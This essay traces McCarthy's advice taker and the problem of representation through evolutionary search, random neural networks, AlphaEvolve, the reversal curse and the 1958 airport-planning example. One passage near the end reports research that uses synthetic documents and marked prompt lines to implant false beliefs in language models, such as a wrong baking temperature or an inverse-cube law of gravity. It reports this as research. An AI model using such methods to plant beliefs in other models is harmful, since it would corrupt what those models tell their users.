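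Evolution can also work on programs that are not trees. In 1996 Lorenz Huelsbergen evolved multiplication routines from machine-language instructions, on a simulated machine that could add but not multiply. Langdon notes in *Genetic Programming entries for Lorenz Huelsbergen* that the experiment compared 2,000 evolutionary runs with a billion random programs, and that every solution found was general. Evolution needed far fewer trials than random search, so Huelsbergen had the better-than-chance result that Minsky had asked for. His language was as low-level as Friedberg's, but he scored a program by how far its answers were from the right ones, whereas Friedberg's teacher could only report success or failure. McCarthy's point about small changes is therefore too strong if it means that step-by-step search always fails on machine code. However, Huelsbergen's programs were only about twelve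 instructions long, and multiplication allows many answers that are nearly right.

A different exception is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Its creator, the ecologist Thomas Ray, started it in January 1990 with a single program of 80 instructions. Ray reports that tens of thousands of self-replicating forms evolved from it. Some were parasites, programs of 45 instructions that were too short to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead.

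*Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* acknowledges McCarthy's difficulty in almost the same terms. In most programming languages the share of programs that work is close to zero, and a random mutation is likely to break one that does. Ray avoided this by designing a new language with 32 instructions of five bits each, so that flipping any bit gives another valid instruction. Herman's instructions also had that property, but it had not been enough. Ray also replaced numbered addresses with patterns, so that a program finds code by searching for a matching sequence. Inserting or deleting an instruction then no longer sends every later jump to the wrong place. Finally, Ray wrote the first creature himself, so Tierra only had to vary a working program rather than find one among all the possible programs.

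Ordinary software is less fragile than the blueprint comparison suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry, Fast and colleagues (2014) made random changes to 22 programs, most of them production software, and found that more than 30% of the changes had no effect on the results of the programs' own tests. Langdon argues from such evidence, and from the success of automatic bug fixing, that ordinary programs are not fragile. He adds that a computer can easily keep mutations grammatical, because the syntax of a programming language is formally defined.

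This counts more against the wart and the ungrammatical drawing than against McCarthy's main claim. A change with no visible effect is a step across one of Minsky's mesas. Such steps help only if they can bring the program within reach of an improvement. Bug fixing starts from a program that is almost right and often copies the missing piece from elsewhere in the same code, so it shows that good programs have other good programs near them. Reaching such a neighbourhood from a random start is much harder.

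### How genes avoid being blueprints

A well-known simulation of evolution by the zoologist Richard Dawkins shows that a search by small random changes can find rare figures quickly if the representation is suitable. His program draws branching figures called biomorphs from nine genes, each with 19 possible values, which allows more than 322 billion figures. In each generation the user picks one of 14 mutated offspring to be the next parent. Dawkins arrived at something that looked like an insect in 29 generations, after looking at only about 400 figures. The genes set such things as width and the number of branchings for a routine that grew the whole figure, so changing one gene changed many lines together.

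Living things resemble this more than they resemble a set of blueprints, although their genes are much less tidy than Dawkins's. Fogel (1994), in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, stresses that no evolved natural system has one gene for each trait. A single gene can affect several traits, many genes can act together on one, and very different genes can lead to the same behaviour. A small change to one gene may therefore alter many behaviours at once. That could help if the changes fit together, or it could be another source of warts.

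In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) address this question in both biology and computing. By evolvability they mean the ability of random variation to sometimes produce an improvement. They argue that mutation and selection do not improve every complex system, and that success depends on the genotype–phenotype map, which is how changes in the genes affect the organism. Computer scientists had already met the same issue as "the representation problem", and McCarthy had described it in 1958.

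Their main proposal was that organisms are modular. Genes that affect several traits mostly affect traits that serve the same function, so a mutation that improves the jaw is unlikely to spoil the foot. Evolution can also change the map from genes to traits, by adding genes or by mutations that alter the effects of other genes. They did not claim to know how modularity arose, and said that too little was known at the time to judge the rival models.

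A well-known experiment from the year before shows what a good map can do. Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring activated a single gene, *eyeless*, in parts of fruit-fly larvae where it is normally inactive, and the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. Adding an eye to a leg in a blueprint would require redrawing every part of the eye, but in the fly it takes something like a new call to an existing subroutine. The comparison has limits, because the researchers intervened deliberately and extra eyes on legs are of little use to a fly. Still, the experiment partly explains how small genetic changes can have large and organised effects, which had puzzled McCarthy.

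This is consistent with McCarthy's claim about small changes, since he had offered the genome as the exception that needed explaining. Small genetic changes can have interesting effects mostly because of how development turns genes into an organism. Genes make interesting changes simple without stating any facts, which casts doubt on a stronger conclusion that a reader might draw, that only something like a language can do this.

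### Nerve nets with random weights

McCarthy's claim about rarity covered nerve nets as well as programs, and later evidence on nerve nets goes against him to some extent. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied what networks compute when their weights are random in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2019). One of their networks had seven on/off inputs, two layers of 40 artificial neurons and a yes/no output. Seven inputs allow 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions.

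They drew ten billion random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. If all functions were equally likely, there would be practically no chance that any two of those ten billion draws would agree. In fact some functions turned up again and again, and the common ones were simple, in the sense that their lists of answers compressed well. The pattern agrees with a bound of the form

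P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants for the network.

Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, asked how much this preference for simplicity matters when a network learns. Complex functions exponentially outnumber simple ones, so a learner without the preference would almost always settle on a complex function that fits its examples but fails on new cases. They found that the networks' preference grows at just the rate needed to offset the growing number of complex functions. When they spread the initial weights more widely, the preference weakened and the networks did worse on new cases when the target function was simple.

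So a random network is much more likely to compute a simple function than McCarthy's remark suggests. How far this refutes him depends on what "interesting" means. Some of the most common simple functions give the same answer for nearly every input. No one expects to find a strong checkers player by choosing weights at random, and the networks in the 2025 study learned by adjusting their weights to fit examples.

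The bound also limits only how common a complex function can be, so a simple function can still be rare. *Random Deep Neural Networks Are Biased Towards Simple Functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2019) proves that, for very wide random networks with n-bit inputs, the nearest input that gets a different answer is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bit changes away, which is nearly five when n is 1,000. For parity the distance is always one, because changing any single bit switches the result between odd and even. The rule behind the opposition is therefore the kind of function that random networks hardly ever produce.

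Networks also avoid Minsky's mesas, which Herman could not. Their weights vary continuously, so a small change in a weight usually makes a small, measurable difference to the output. A training procedure can calculate, for every weight at once, which direction of change would reduce the error. This approach changes how behaviour is represented and assigns credit, both without random search.

### Edits proposed by a language model

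Another way around McCarthy's difficulty is to keep ordinary programs but have a language model, trained on large amounts of text and code, propose edits to them instead of changing them at random.

Lehman, Gordon, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared the two kinds of change directly, also using parity. They introduced between one and five bugs into a correct program for four-bit parity and measured how often a single mutation repaired them all. With the random mutations of genetic programming, the success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and with five bugs no mutation succeeded. A model trained on programmers' code edits and asked to fix the bugs did far better, because it could correct several lines in one step. Five scattered corrections are a large change to the program's text, but they can be described briefly as "fix the bugs".

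Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applied this method to open problems. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which Gemini models receive earlier programs with their scores and propose changes to the code. An automatic evaluator runs each new program, and the system stores the promising ones to use in later proposals. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The program that led to this result had accumulated 15 successive changes, many affecting several parts of the code.

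Tests with parts of the system removed indicate that the improvement depended on both selection and the quality of the proposals. Performance fell when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop and had the model work from the same starting program each time. It also fell when they used only a smaller model, and when they left out the background information about the problem.

Useful programs are still rare among all possible texts, and a random change to a line of code is no more likely to be interesting than it was in 1958. AlphaEvolve is consistent with both of these claims by McCarthy because it does not change code at random. Its language model has learned from existing code which programs people write and how they alter them, so it almost never proposes the vast majority of possible edits. It can make a change that an expert could describe in a sentence, such as trying a different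 optimisation method, in a single step, even if the change affects a hundred lines. The evaluator gives graded scores, as Huelsbergen's did, and the method cannot be applied to problems that lack a reliable score that is quick to compute.

The language model in AlphaEvolve does not change during the search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead keep training the model on the results of its own attempts at the one problem it is trying to solve, so each round alters which changes it is likely to propose next. With an openly available model, their system improved on AlphaEvolve's best result for the Erdős minimum overlap problem, a question about how evenly one can split a set of numbers. McCarthy had asked for a machine that could improve the mechanism by which it improves. In this system, that mechanism is a set of network weights, which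 the search adjusts as it runs.

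## Learning by being told, and drawing the consequences

McCarthy wanted people to be able to tell a machine how to improve, while random search, evolution and training all leave it to find improvements for itself. In *Programs with Common Sense* he based his plan on the idea that a program can learn something only if it is first "capable of being told it". In a 1971 draft of "Generality in Artificial Intelligence", he credited Alan Turing with having earlier proposed a child-program that would learn from its experience and "from what it has been told". But Turing had treated telling as one source of knowledge among others, and McCarthy made the ability to be told a requirement for all learning.

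### From a simple representation to a sentence

This "told" principle follows fairly directly from the claim about simple representation. If a machine can represent an abstraction simply, a teacher who knows its notation can write the representation down and enter it. So if nobody can tell a machine about the opposition in checkers, the machine has no simple way to represent it and probably can't discover it either. This gave McCarthy a practical test of whether a language is good enough, because an engineer can try to state an improvement in it long before anyone has built a mechanism that learns. He also set the demanding standard that teaching a machine should require no more knowledge of its insides than teaching a person does.

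McCarthy needed a second premise to conclude that the representation should be a sentence. He said that language was the only way "we know of" to express abstractions such as the opposition, and gave this as his reason for programming a system that "reasons verbally". This was a claim about what was known in 1958, not about what is possible, so it could go out of date. Neural networks have since acquired abstractions from examples without anyone stating them.

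Even for 1958, the premise favours language over adjustable weights but gives no reason to prefer sentences of logic to lines of code. A programming language is also a language, and Samuel had already expressed the opposition in one when he wrote the feature MOVE. McCarthy argued for logic over code separately, by comparing two ways of giving instructions.

### Orders and facts

People instruct computers mainly in imperative sentences, which order one action after another, but they instruct each other mainly in declarative sentences, which describe the situation, adding a few imperatives to say what they want. McCarthy saw two advantages in imperatives. The machine works faster because the procedure is already laid out, and the programmer can start with a machine that has no prior knowledge.

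He listed four advantages of declarative sentences. Suppose someone tells a program that plans outings for tourists, "The museum is closed on Mondays."

- The program can make use of what it already knows. If it knows that tomorrow is Monday, it can leave the museum out of tomorrow's plan, although the teacher never mentioned tomorrow.
- The sentence has logical consequences, and a designer can arrange for the program to have the simpler ones available. The same fact lets it answer a visitor's question about opening days and notice that a booking for next Monday must be a mistake.
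- The order of the sentences matters much less, which makes afterthoughts easy. If the teacher adds a week later that the only way into the café is through the museum, the program can work out that nobody can get to the café on Mondays.
- The effect of the sentence depends less on the state the program was in before, so the teacher needs to know less about that state.

A programmer could instead write, "When planning a Monday, skip the museum." The program can follow that order directly, but the visitor's question, the booking and the café would each need an order of their own. The declarative sentence serves all four purposes because it leaves open what the program will do with it. The program must therefore work out how to use the sentence each time, which takes computation that McCarthy's list does not include, and a program that draws no conclusions from the sentence cannot use it at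 all.

### Common sense as a property of programs

McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows.

The word "immediate" is needed because no machine could deduce everything. From any sentence P, one can deduce "P or Q" for every Q, so even one fact has endless consequences. "Sufficiently wide" has no exact meaning, and how much is enough presumably depends on the task. In *Teaching Perception*, for example, Connell (2019) set out to build a robot advice taker that a user could instruct by talking to it. On every cycle the robot works out again what follows from the facts in its memory, but it stops after two steps, because unlimited deduction can grow out of control and because rules supplied by people often contradict each other in the long run.

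In everyday speech, common sense also includes knowledge, such as that dropped cups break. McCarthy's definition requires no particular knowledge, so a program with facts only about museums could satisfy it. He said only that he expected the property to have much in common with what we call common sense in people. The property was meant to let people teach a program by telling it facts. If they also had to spell out consequences, such as that a closed museum is a bad place to visit, teaching this way would have no advantage over writing a program.

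### Skills and faces

The "told" principle has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that whatever a program learns must be a state someone could have put it into directly. This is almost trivially true of a digital computer, since whatever it has learned is a pattern in its memory that an engineer could copy into another machine. The strong reading is that whatever a program learns must be something a teacher could state in a sentence. McCarthy seems to have meant something close to the strong one, because he compared instructing the machine with instructing a person.

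Skills are the obvious difficulty. In *Personal Knowledge*, published in the same year as the Teddington symposium, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. For a given angle of imbalance, they steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not enable anyone to ride. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported more direct evidence in 1962. Her patient H.M., who could form almost no new memories of events, got steadily better over three days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. On the later days he did not remember having done it before, and he had acquired the skill without retaining anything he was told about it.

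A defender of the strong reading could answer that Polanyi did state the rule, and that an engineer can program a bicycle robot from such an equation. This reply is fair for balancing but works much less well for faces. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, yet nobody knows a description that would let a stranger do it as reliably. One could write down each of the millions of weights in a face-recognition network as a sentence, such as "weight 1 is 0.37". If that counts as telling, the strong reading is no stronger than the weak one. But if the sentences have to be short and in terms that a teacher understands, then as far as anyone knows the strong reading is false for faces.

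Connell's robot shows that learning by being told relies on words that get their connection to the world in some other way. A user can teach it that orange striped things are tigers, and that checking for stripes is a good way to find out what something is. The robot combines the two when an orange striped object appears. But the user cannot tell it what orange or stripes look like. Built-in vision routines, which may be neural networks, recognize those.

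The weak reading is safe but gives no reason to build a machine that works with sentences, and the strong reading is false as a general law of learning. McCarthy needed only a claim in between, that a machine must be able to learn from being told the kinds of things people teach each other by talking, such as the opposition.

### Fodor's argument that learning adds no new concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor started from a similar thought and reached a far more radical conclusion. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that nobody can learn a concept richer than those they can already express:

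1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about which things fall under it and to test them.
2. The correct hypothesis has the form "something is a C if and only if it is F".
3. A learner can form this hypothesis only by already having an expression F that picks out the same things as C.
4. The learner could therefore express C from the start, and has only learned a new label for it.

Fodor concluded that people must be born with their basic concepts. In a machine, the designer would have to supply them.

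Fodor asked whether a learner can express a concept at all, however long the expression, while McCarthy asked whether it can do so briefly. By Fodor's standard, a defined word such as "exactly one of these two" adds nothing to a language that already has "and", "or" and "not", but it may determine whether a learner can meet McCarthy's condition, as it did for the parity rule. Fodor accepted that abbreviations can help a thinker with a limited memory, but he denied that they make the language richer.

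The developmental psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children do acquire richer concepts, using whole numbers as her main example. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless rhyme. Over many months they work out which words go with one, two and three objects, quantities they can tell apart without counting. Then they notice that the next word in the rhyme goes with one more object, and extend this to the whole list. On Carey's account, the number words are placeholders that get part of their meaning from their order in the list, before the child can define any of them.

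Lance Rips and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this account. A child's experience with small sets fits ordinary counting, but it fits equally well with numbers that start again from one after reaching some limit. They argued that to choose correctly, the child must already have an idea of a sequence that never loops or ends. The objection is serious, and Carey's last step still needs explaining.

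Fodor's first step looks more vulnerable. A network that adjusts its weights to reduce its errors can acquire a concept without first having an expression for it. Fodor could refuse to call this learning, but that need not matter to an engineer who wants a machine that has the concept. Fodor's argument does apply to a machine that learns by choosing among sentences, which is what McCarthy hoped the advice taker would eventually do.

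### Telling a network something in its prompt

There are two ways to tell a language model something. One is to include the statement in the prompt, the text the model receives along with a question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The other is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the statement. This changes the weights so that nobody has to repeat the statement later.

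Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, tested the first way and traced their line of work back to the advice taker. They thought that having to write knowledge in a formal notation had been a major obstacle, and asked whether a network could reason from rules in English. A program randomly generated small theories of up to 16 facts and nine rules, worked out everything that followed from them, and translated the theories into simple English. One theory might state that Bob is big, that big people are rough and that all rough people are green. The network had to decide whether a statement such as "Bob is green" was true, and anything that did not follow from the theory counted as false.

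The researchers trained separate copies of the RoBERTa network on problems of different depths, where depth is the number of steps from the given facts to the answer. They tested all the copies on new theories that needed up to five steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps needed | Trained on up to 1 step | Trained on up to 2 steps | Trained on up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
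| 1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

Scores can fall below 50% because the answer to most of the deeper questions is "true", and a network that can't follow the chain probably tends to answer "false". The copy trained on three steps evidently learned something that carried over to longer chains.

The network had not learned to do exactly what a theorem prover does, however. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that the proof depended on, the answer should always have changed from true to false, but it changed only 81% of the time. Rewording had a larger effect. When crowdworkers rewrote the facts and rules in freer English, the best of the original networks scored 66.6%. A network trained on other reworded examples scored 98.8%.

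Easy problems also made the networks look more capable than they were. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, pointed out that a fast standard procedure can solve problems like those in the 2020 tests, so they generated much harder ones. With more than 100,000 training examples, networks still scored over 90% on some of these. Networks trained on problems with 12 variables also did far better than chance on problems with 30. But the results depended heavily on the choice of training examples, and the researchers judged the networks to be far from having learned a robust method of deduction. Both studies used networks that are small by today's standards, so their scores don't show the limits of what later models can do.

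These networks partly met McCarthy's definition. They could deduce immediate consequences and some less immediate ones, but only when someone gave them a statement to judge. McCarthy wanted a program to draw its conclusions without being asked.

### Facts that a model learns only in one direction

Facts that a model has learned through training can be much harder for it to use than facts in its prompt. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that a model recalled 80% of 100 facts when they were in the prompt and 30% of the same facts when they had been written into its weights.

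The best-known failure is in reversing a fact, an inference so obvious that people hardly notice making it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts about fictitious people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*". They wrote 30 versions of each fact, always with the name and the description in the same order, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but 0.0% of the time when they put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a name picked at random.

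Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child in only 33%. They considered this evidence more tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 had seen, and its makers may have trained it not to reveal personal information. Yet GPT-4 easily reversed a statement in its prompt, so it could draw the inference even though training on a fact did not make it do so.

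"A is B" does not always imply "B is A", since every robin is a bird but not every bird is a robin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore recommends testing only pairs in which the second statement follows from the first. The 2023 experiment meets this standard because each description was meant to fit exactly one person. The reversed statement is then about as immediate as a consequence can be, and a program that misses it lacks common sense as McCarthy defined it.

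Word order seems to be the cause. A standard language model learns to predict each next word from the words before it, so a sentence that puts a name before a description trains it to produce the description from the name, but not the reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments. The failures did not come from misunderstanding inverse relations, and they largely disappeared when the training text contained both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but the names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

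Models trained in the ordinary way still had the problem in 2026. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) used sets of facts in which many examples appeared in both directions, so that a model could learn that the relation was reversible. On facts shown in only one direction, models trained by next-word prediction still scored close to 0% in reverse. Models trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in the sentence did much better. On the fictitious celebrities, one scored 86.4% and another 45.0%. Both fell to 0% if the training never hid the name, which suggests that they had practised the reverse question rather than deduced its answer. Their internal activity also suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept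 next-word prediction but altered the training data, which raised a small model's reverse score from almost zero to 50%.

### Knowing a fact and being able to use it

Reversal is one case of a wider gap between learning a fact and being able to retrieve it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy saw these facts only in plain statements, while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both then received the same training on new countries, in plain statements only. Both copies gave the new capitals almost perfectly when tested in that form. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first copy got 0.0% right and the second 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts did not raise the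 first copy's score.

The second copy's gain was largely independent of any particular fact. When Jang and colleagues prepared a model with wrong capitals, it still answered 64% of the list questions about the new countries correctly. McCarthy hoped that a teacher could tell a machine something without knowing much about its previous state. Here, both copies learned the same facts equally well, but whether a copy could use them outside the wording in which it had learned them depended on its previous state.

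Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which of the facts a model knows help it to learn more. They assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent, such as the crab to Europe, and trained models to associate Paris and other places with the right animals without mentioning continents. Then they asked about places left out of the training, such as Munich. A model can answer "crab" only by using its knowledge that Munich and Paris are on the same continent. The researchers did this for 70 relations in eleven models. They called some facts inert because a model could recall them but they did not help it with the new task.

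The best predictor of success was how simply the model represented the original fact. Mehri and Schütze measured this by testing whether weighted sums of the model's internal activity for "Munich" could pick out Europe. Across relations, this measure's correlation with success on the new task was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. It was still at least 0.70 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the facts and how often the places occur in text. This resembles McCarthy's claim about simple representation, although the network contains no sentences. The correlation doesn't establish whether making a fact simpler to read would also make it more useful.

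### Instructions in place of examples

A model that can learn a procedure from a description may need far fewer examples. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Programming by Backprop*, using short, randomly generated programs that do arithmetic. They first trained a model on the code of 100 programs, together with worked examples of what the programs do. Then they trained it on the code of 100 other programs, with no examples. The model was right 37% of the time when asked to work out the results of this second set from the programs' names alone. Either stage of training alone had little or no effect.

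Training on a program's code worked as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of it, though this doesn't count the first stage of training, which taught the model how code relates to behaviour. The advantage of code was clearest when the examples were unrepresentative. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. A model trained on examples that overrepresented certain shifts did worse on the others, while a model trained on the code did about equally well on all of them. Combining code and examples gave the best results.

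The researchers call the code "declarative" because it describes a behaviour without demonstrating it, but in McCarthy's terms it consists mostly of imperatives. The models learned better from this code than from English descriptions of the same programs. The experiment therefore supports telling a machine how to behave over showing it examples, but it is not evidence that facts work better than orders. The models also followed an instruction less reliably after training on it than when it was in the prompt.

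### How firmly a model holds what it has been told

The prompt has done better in every comparison so far, but it does worse when someone challenges the fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make the language model Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. They put some of these facts in the most persuasive prompts they could find. For fine-tuning, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true. They also tried changing a fact directly in the model's weights.

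When the model was given the false fact in a prompt or trained on the documents, it used the fact even where it was only indirectly relevant, for example when writing software for an oven. Direct changes to the weights mostly didn't produce this result. The researchers then told the model to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on the documents usually defended it. Flagrantly false facts were the exception. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

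Variety in the documents greatly helped the trained facts carry over to new tasks. McCarthy imagined a teacher who makes a statement once. To get a model to treat one sentence as its own knowledge, Slocum and colleagues wrote out thousands of contexts in which it might matter. The training text therefore already contained many of the consequences that McCarthy's machine was supposed to deduce.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a small model once, rather than separately for each fact, to treat any new fact on a marked line as something it knew. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a marked line stating its fact. The rate at which the model acted on a fact without mentioning the line as its source rose from 9% before this training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with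 10,000. The 9% understates how often the original model went along with the facts, because when it did, it nearly always mentioned where they had come from. That counted as a failure here but would be desirable in a machine that takes advice from several people. When challenged repeatedly, the new model held on to its facts better than a model that had only been prompted, but less well than models trained on each fact separately.

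## The advice taker and the trip to the airport

In *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, McCarthy (1963) explained that the advice taker got its name from the hope that giving the program new facts as advice would improve its behavior without anyone rewriting it. His 1958 paper outlines the design and gives one example, in which a man is sitting at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to get to the airport. In *Getting to the Airport*, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues call this the oldest planning problem in AI. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

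### The parts of the machine

The advice taker was to store everything as expressions. An expression is either a single term, such as "desk", or a sequence of other expressions, and the machine holds it as a list. The sentence at(I, desk) becomes the list (at I desk), and want(at(I, airport)) becomes the nested list (want (at I airport)). Some expressions are declarative sentences, and others name individuals, functions or programs.

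McCarthy expected the machine to need only one rule of inference, which would combine modus ponens with the substitution of names for variables. If these were separate steps, the machine would first have to write out special cases of a general rule. If the memory holds 1,000 names, a rule with three variables has a billion special cases, and McCarthy did not want to overload the machine with them. The combined rule derives the conclusion directly from a general rule and matching facts.

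The program's immediate deduction routine applies this rule. It takes a list of premises and, in the first version, writes down everything that follows from them in one step. It uses no knowledge of the subject under discussion. McCarthy wrote in *Programs with Common Sense* that the machine's intelligence, "if any", would lie in the procedures that choose the routine's premises. He ruled out giving the routine everything the machine knows, because that would take too long. A million facts form 10¹² ordered pairs, so a machine that compared every pair at 40,000 a second would need more than nine months for a single step.

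The machine therefore needs a way to store facts, so McCarthy gave each "object" a property list, which holds the facts about it that its name doesn't already imply. He wrote that the number 3812 is not an object for most people, because they know only what they can work out from its digits, but 1776 is an object for most Americans, because they remember that their revolution started in that year. The machine could also add a conclusion to a property list if it had been hard to deduce, to avoid deducing it again.

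In each cycle of the program, the deduction routine works through a list, and the machine obeys any conclusions that are imperative sentences. It may print something, move a sentence to another list, or start deducing again from a different list. A conclusion can therefore direct the machine's reasoning as well as its actions. Sandewall (2008), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, calls this a deliberating system because it keeps drawing conclusions about its situation and its possible actions. A reactive system, by contrast, idles until someone asks it a question.

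### From sixteen premises to one order

The premises below are numbered as in the 1959 printing (a later web version has 17 premises). A comma between conditions means "and". The expression go(x, y, z) means going from x to y by the means z, and prog(y, u) means doing y and then u. "Canachult" is apparently short for "can achieve ultimately".

| | Premise | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(I, desk) | I am at my desk. |
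| 2 | at(desk, home) | The desk is at home. |
| 3 | at(car, home) | The car is at home. |
| 4 | at(home, county) | My home is in the county. |
| 5 | at(airport, county) | The airport is in the county. |
| 6 | transitive(at) | "At" is a transitive relation. |
| 7 | transitive(u) → (u(x, y), u(y, z) → u(x, z)) | If a transitive relation links x to y and y to z, it links x to z. |
| 8 | at(I, y), walkable(x), at(y, x), at(z, x) → can(go(y, z, walking)) | If I am at y, and y and z are in the same walkable place, I can walk from y to z. |
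| 9 | at(I, car), at(car, y), drivable(x), at(y, x), at(z, x) → can(go(y, z, driving)) | If I am at the car, the car is at y, and y and z are in the same drivable place, I can drive from y to z. |
| 10 | walkable(home) | Home is walkable. |
| 11 | drivable(county) | The county is drivable. |
| 12 | did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y) | If I have gone from x to y, I am at y. |
| 13 | want(at(I, airport)) | I want to be at the airport. |
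| 14 | (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z) | If I can do y whenever x is true, and z is true once I have done y, then y leads from x to z. |
| 15 | canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v) | If y leads from x to z and u leads from z to v, then y followed by u leads from x to v. |
| 16 | x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y) | If x is true, y followed by z leads from x to w, and I want w, then do y. |

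Only premises 1 and 13 are specific to this problem. McCarthy argued that a machine as good as a person at finding its way around would already have the others in memory. He insisted on this because the machine would not be showing common sense if its builder had supplied premises just for this trip.

The argument then takes eight steps:

| | Conclusion | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking)) | 2, 3, 8, 10 |
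| 18 | at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving)) | 3, 4, 5, 9, 11 |
| 19 | did(go(desk, car, walking)) → at(I, car) | 12 |
| 20 | did(go(home, airport, driving)) → at(I, airport) | 12 |
| 21 | canachult(at(I, desk), go(desk, car, walking), at(I, car)) | 14, 17, 19 |
| 22 | canachult(at(I, car), go(home, airport, driving), at(I, airport)) | 14, 18, 20 |
| 23 | canachult(at(I, desk), prog(*walk*, *drive*), at(I, airport)), where *walk* is the action in 21 and *drive* is the action in 22 | 15, 21, 22 |
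| 24 | do(go(desk, car, walking)) | 1, 13, 16, 23 |

Step 17 applies the walking rule with "home" as the walkable place. The desk and the car are both there, so the only remaining condition is that I am at the desk. Step 18 applies the driving rule in the same way, with "county" as the drivable place and the condition that I am at the car. I am not yet at the car, but the machine can still use the sentence because it states only what would be possible if I were. Steps 19 and 20 state where each trip ends. Steps 21 and 22 combine ability and result, and step 23 joins the walk and the drive into a plan. Step 24, the only order, instructs the machine to carry out the first action in the plan. No step concludes that anyone has reached the airport.

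### Finding the premises

This argument is easy once the sixteen premises are on a list by themselves. McCarthy gave a tentative account of how the premises would get onto that list.

At the start, a "main list" holds only want(at(I, airport)). An observation routine looks at this list and notes the form of the sentence on it. The machine then applies the deduction routine to that note together with its "standing orders", a short list of sentences that hardly ever changes. The standing orders make it look up property lists, from the most specific to the most general:

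- Under want(at(I, airport)) it probably finds nothing, unless it has had this problem before.
- Under want(at(I, x)), the general problem of getting somewhere, it finds premises 6 to 9 and 12. It also finds an instruction to observe where it is, which supplies premise 1.
- Under want(x), the problem of getting anything at all, it finds premises 14 to 16.

Next it looks for information about going from the desk to the airport and presumably finds none. So it looks for a place that contains both, working up from the desk to the home to the county, and from the airport to the county. This leads it to the driving rule, which requires being at the car. The machine then does the same kind of search for the shorter trip from the desk to the car and finds the walking rule. During these searches it also picks up the remaining facts about locations.

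McCarthy wrote the premises in a formal language but described this search, which was supposed to supply the intelligence, almost entirely in English. He had not worked out the contents of the standing orders or a notation for the observations. The search also succeeds only because someone has filed the rules about walking and driving under the goal of getting somewhere. McCarthy said he hoped readers would find this filing plausible.

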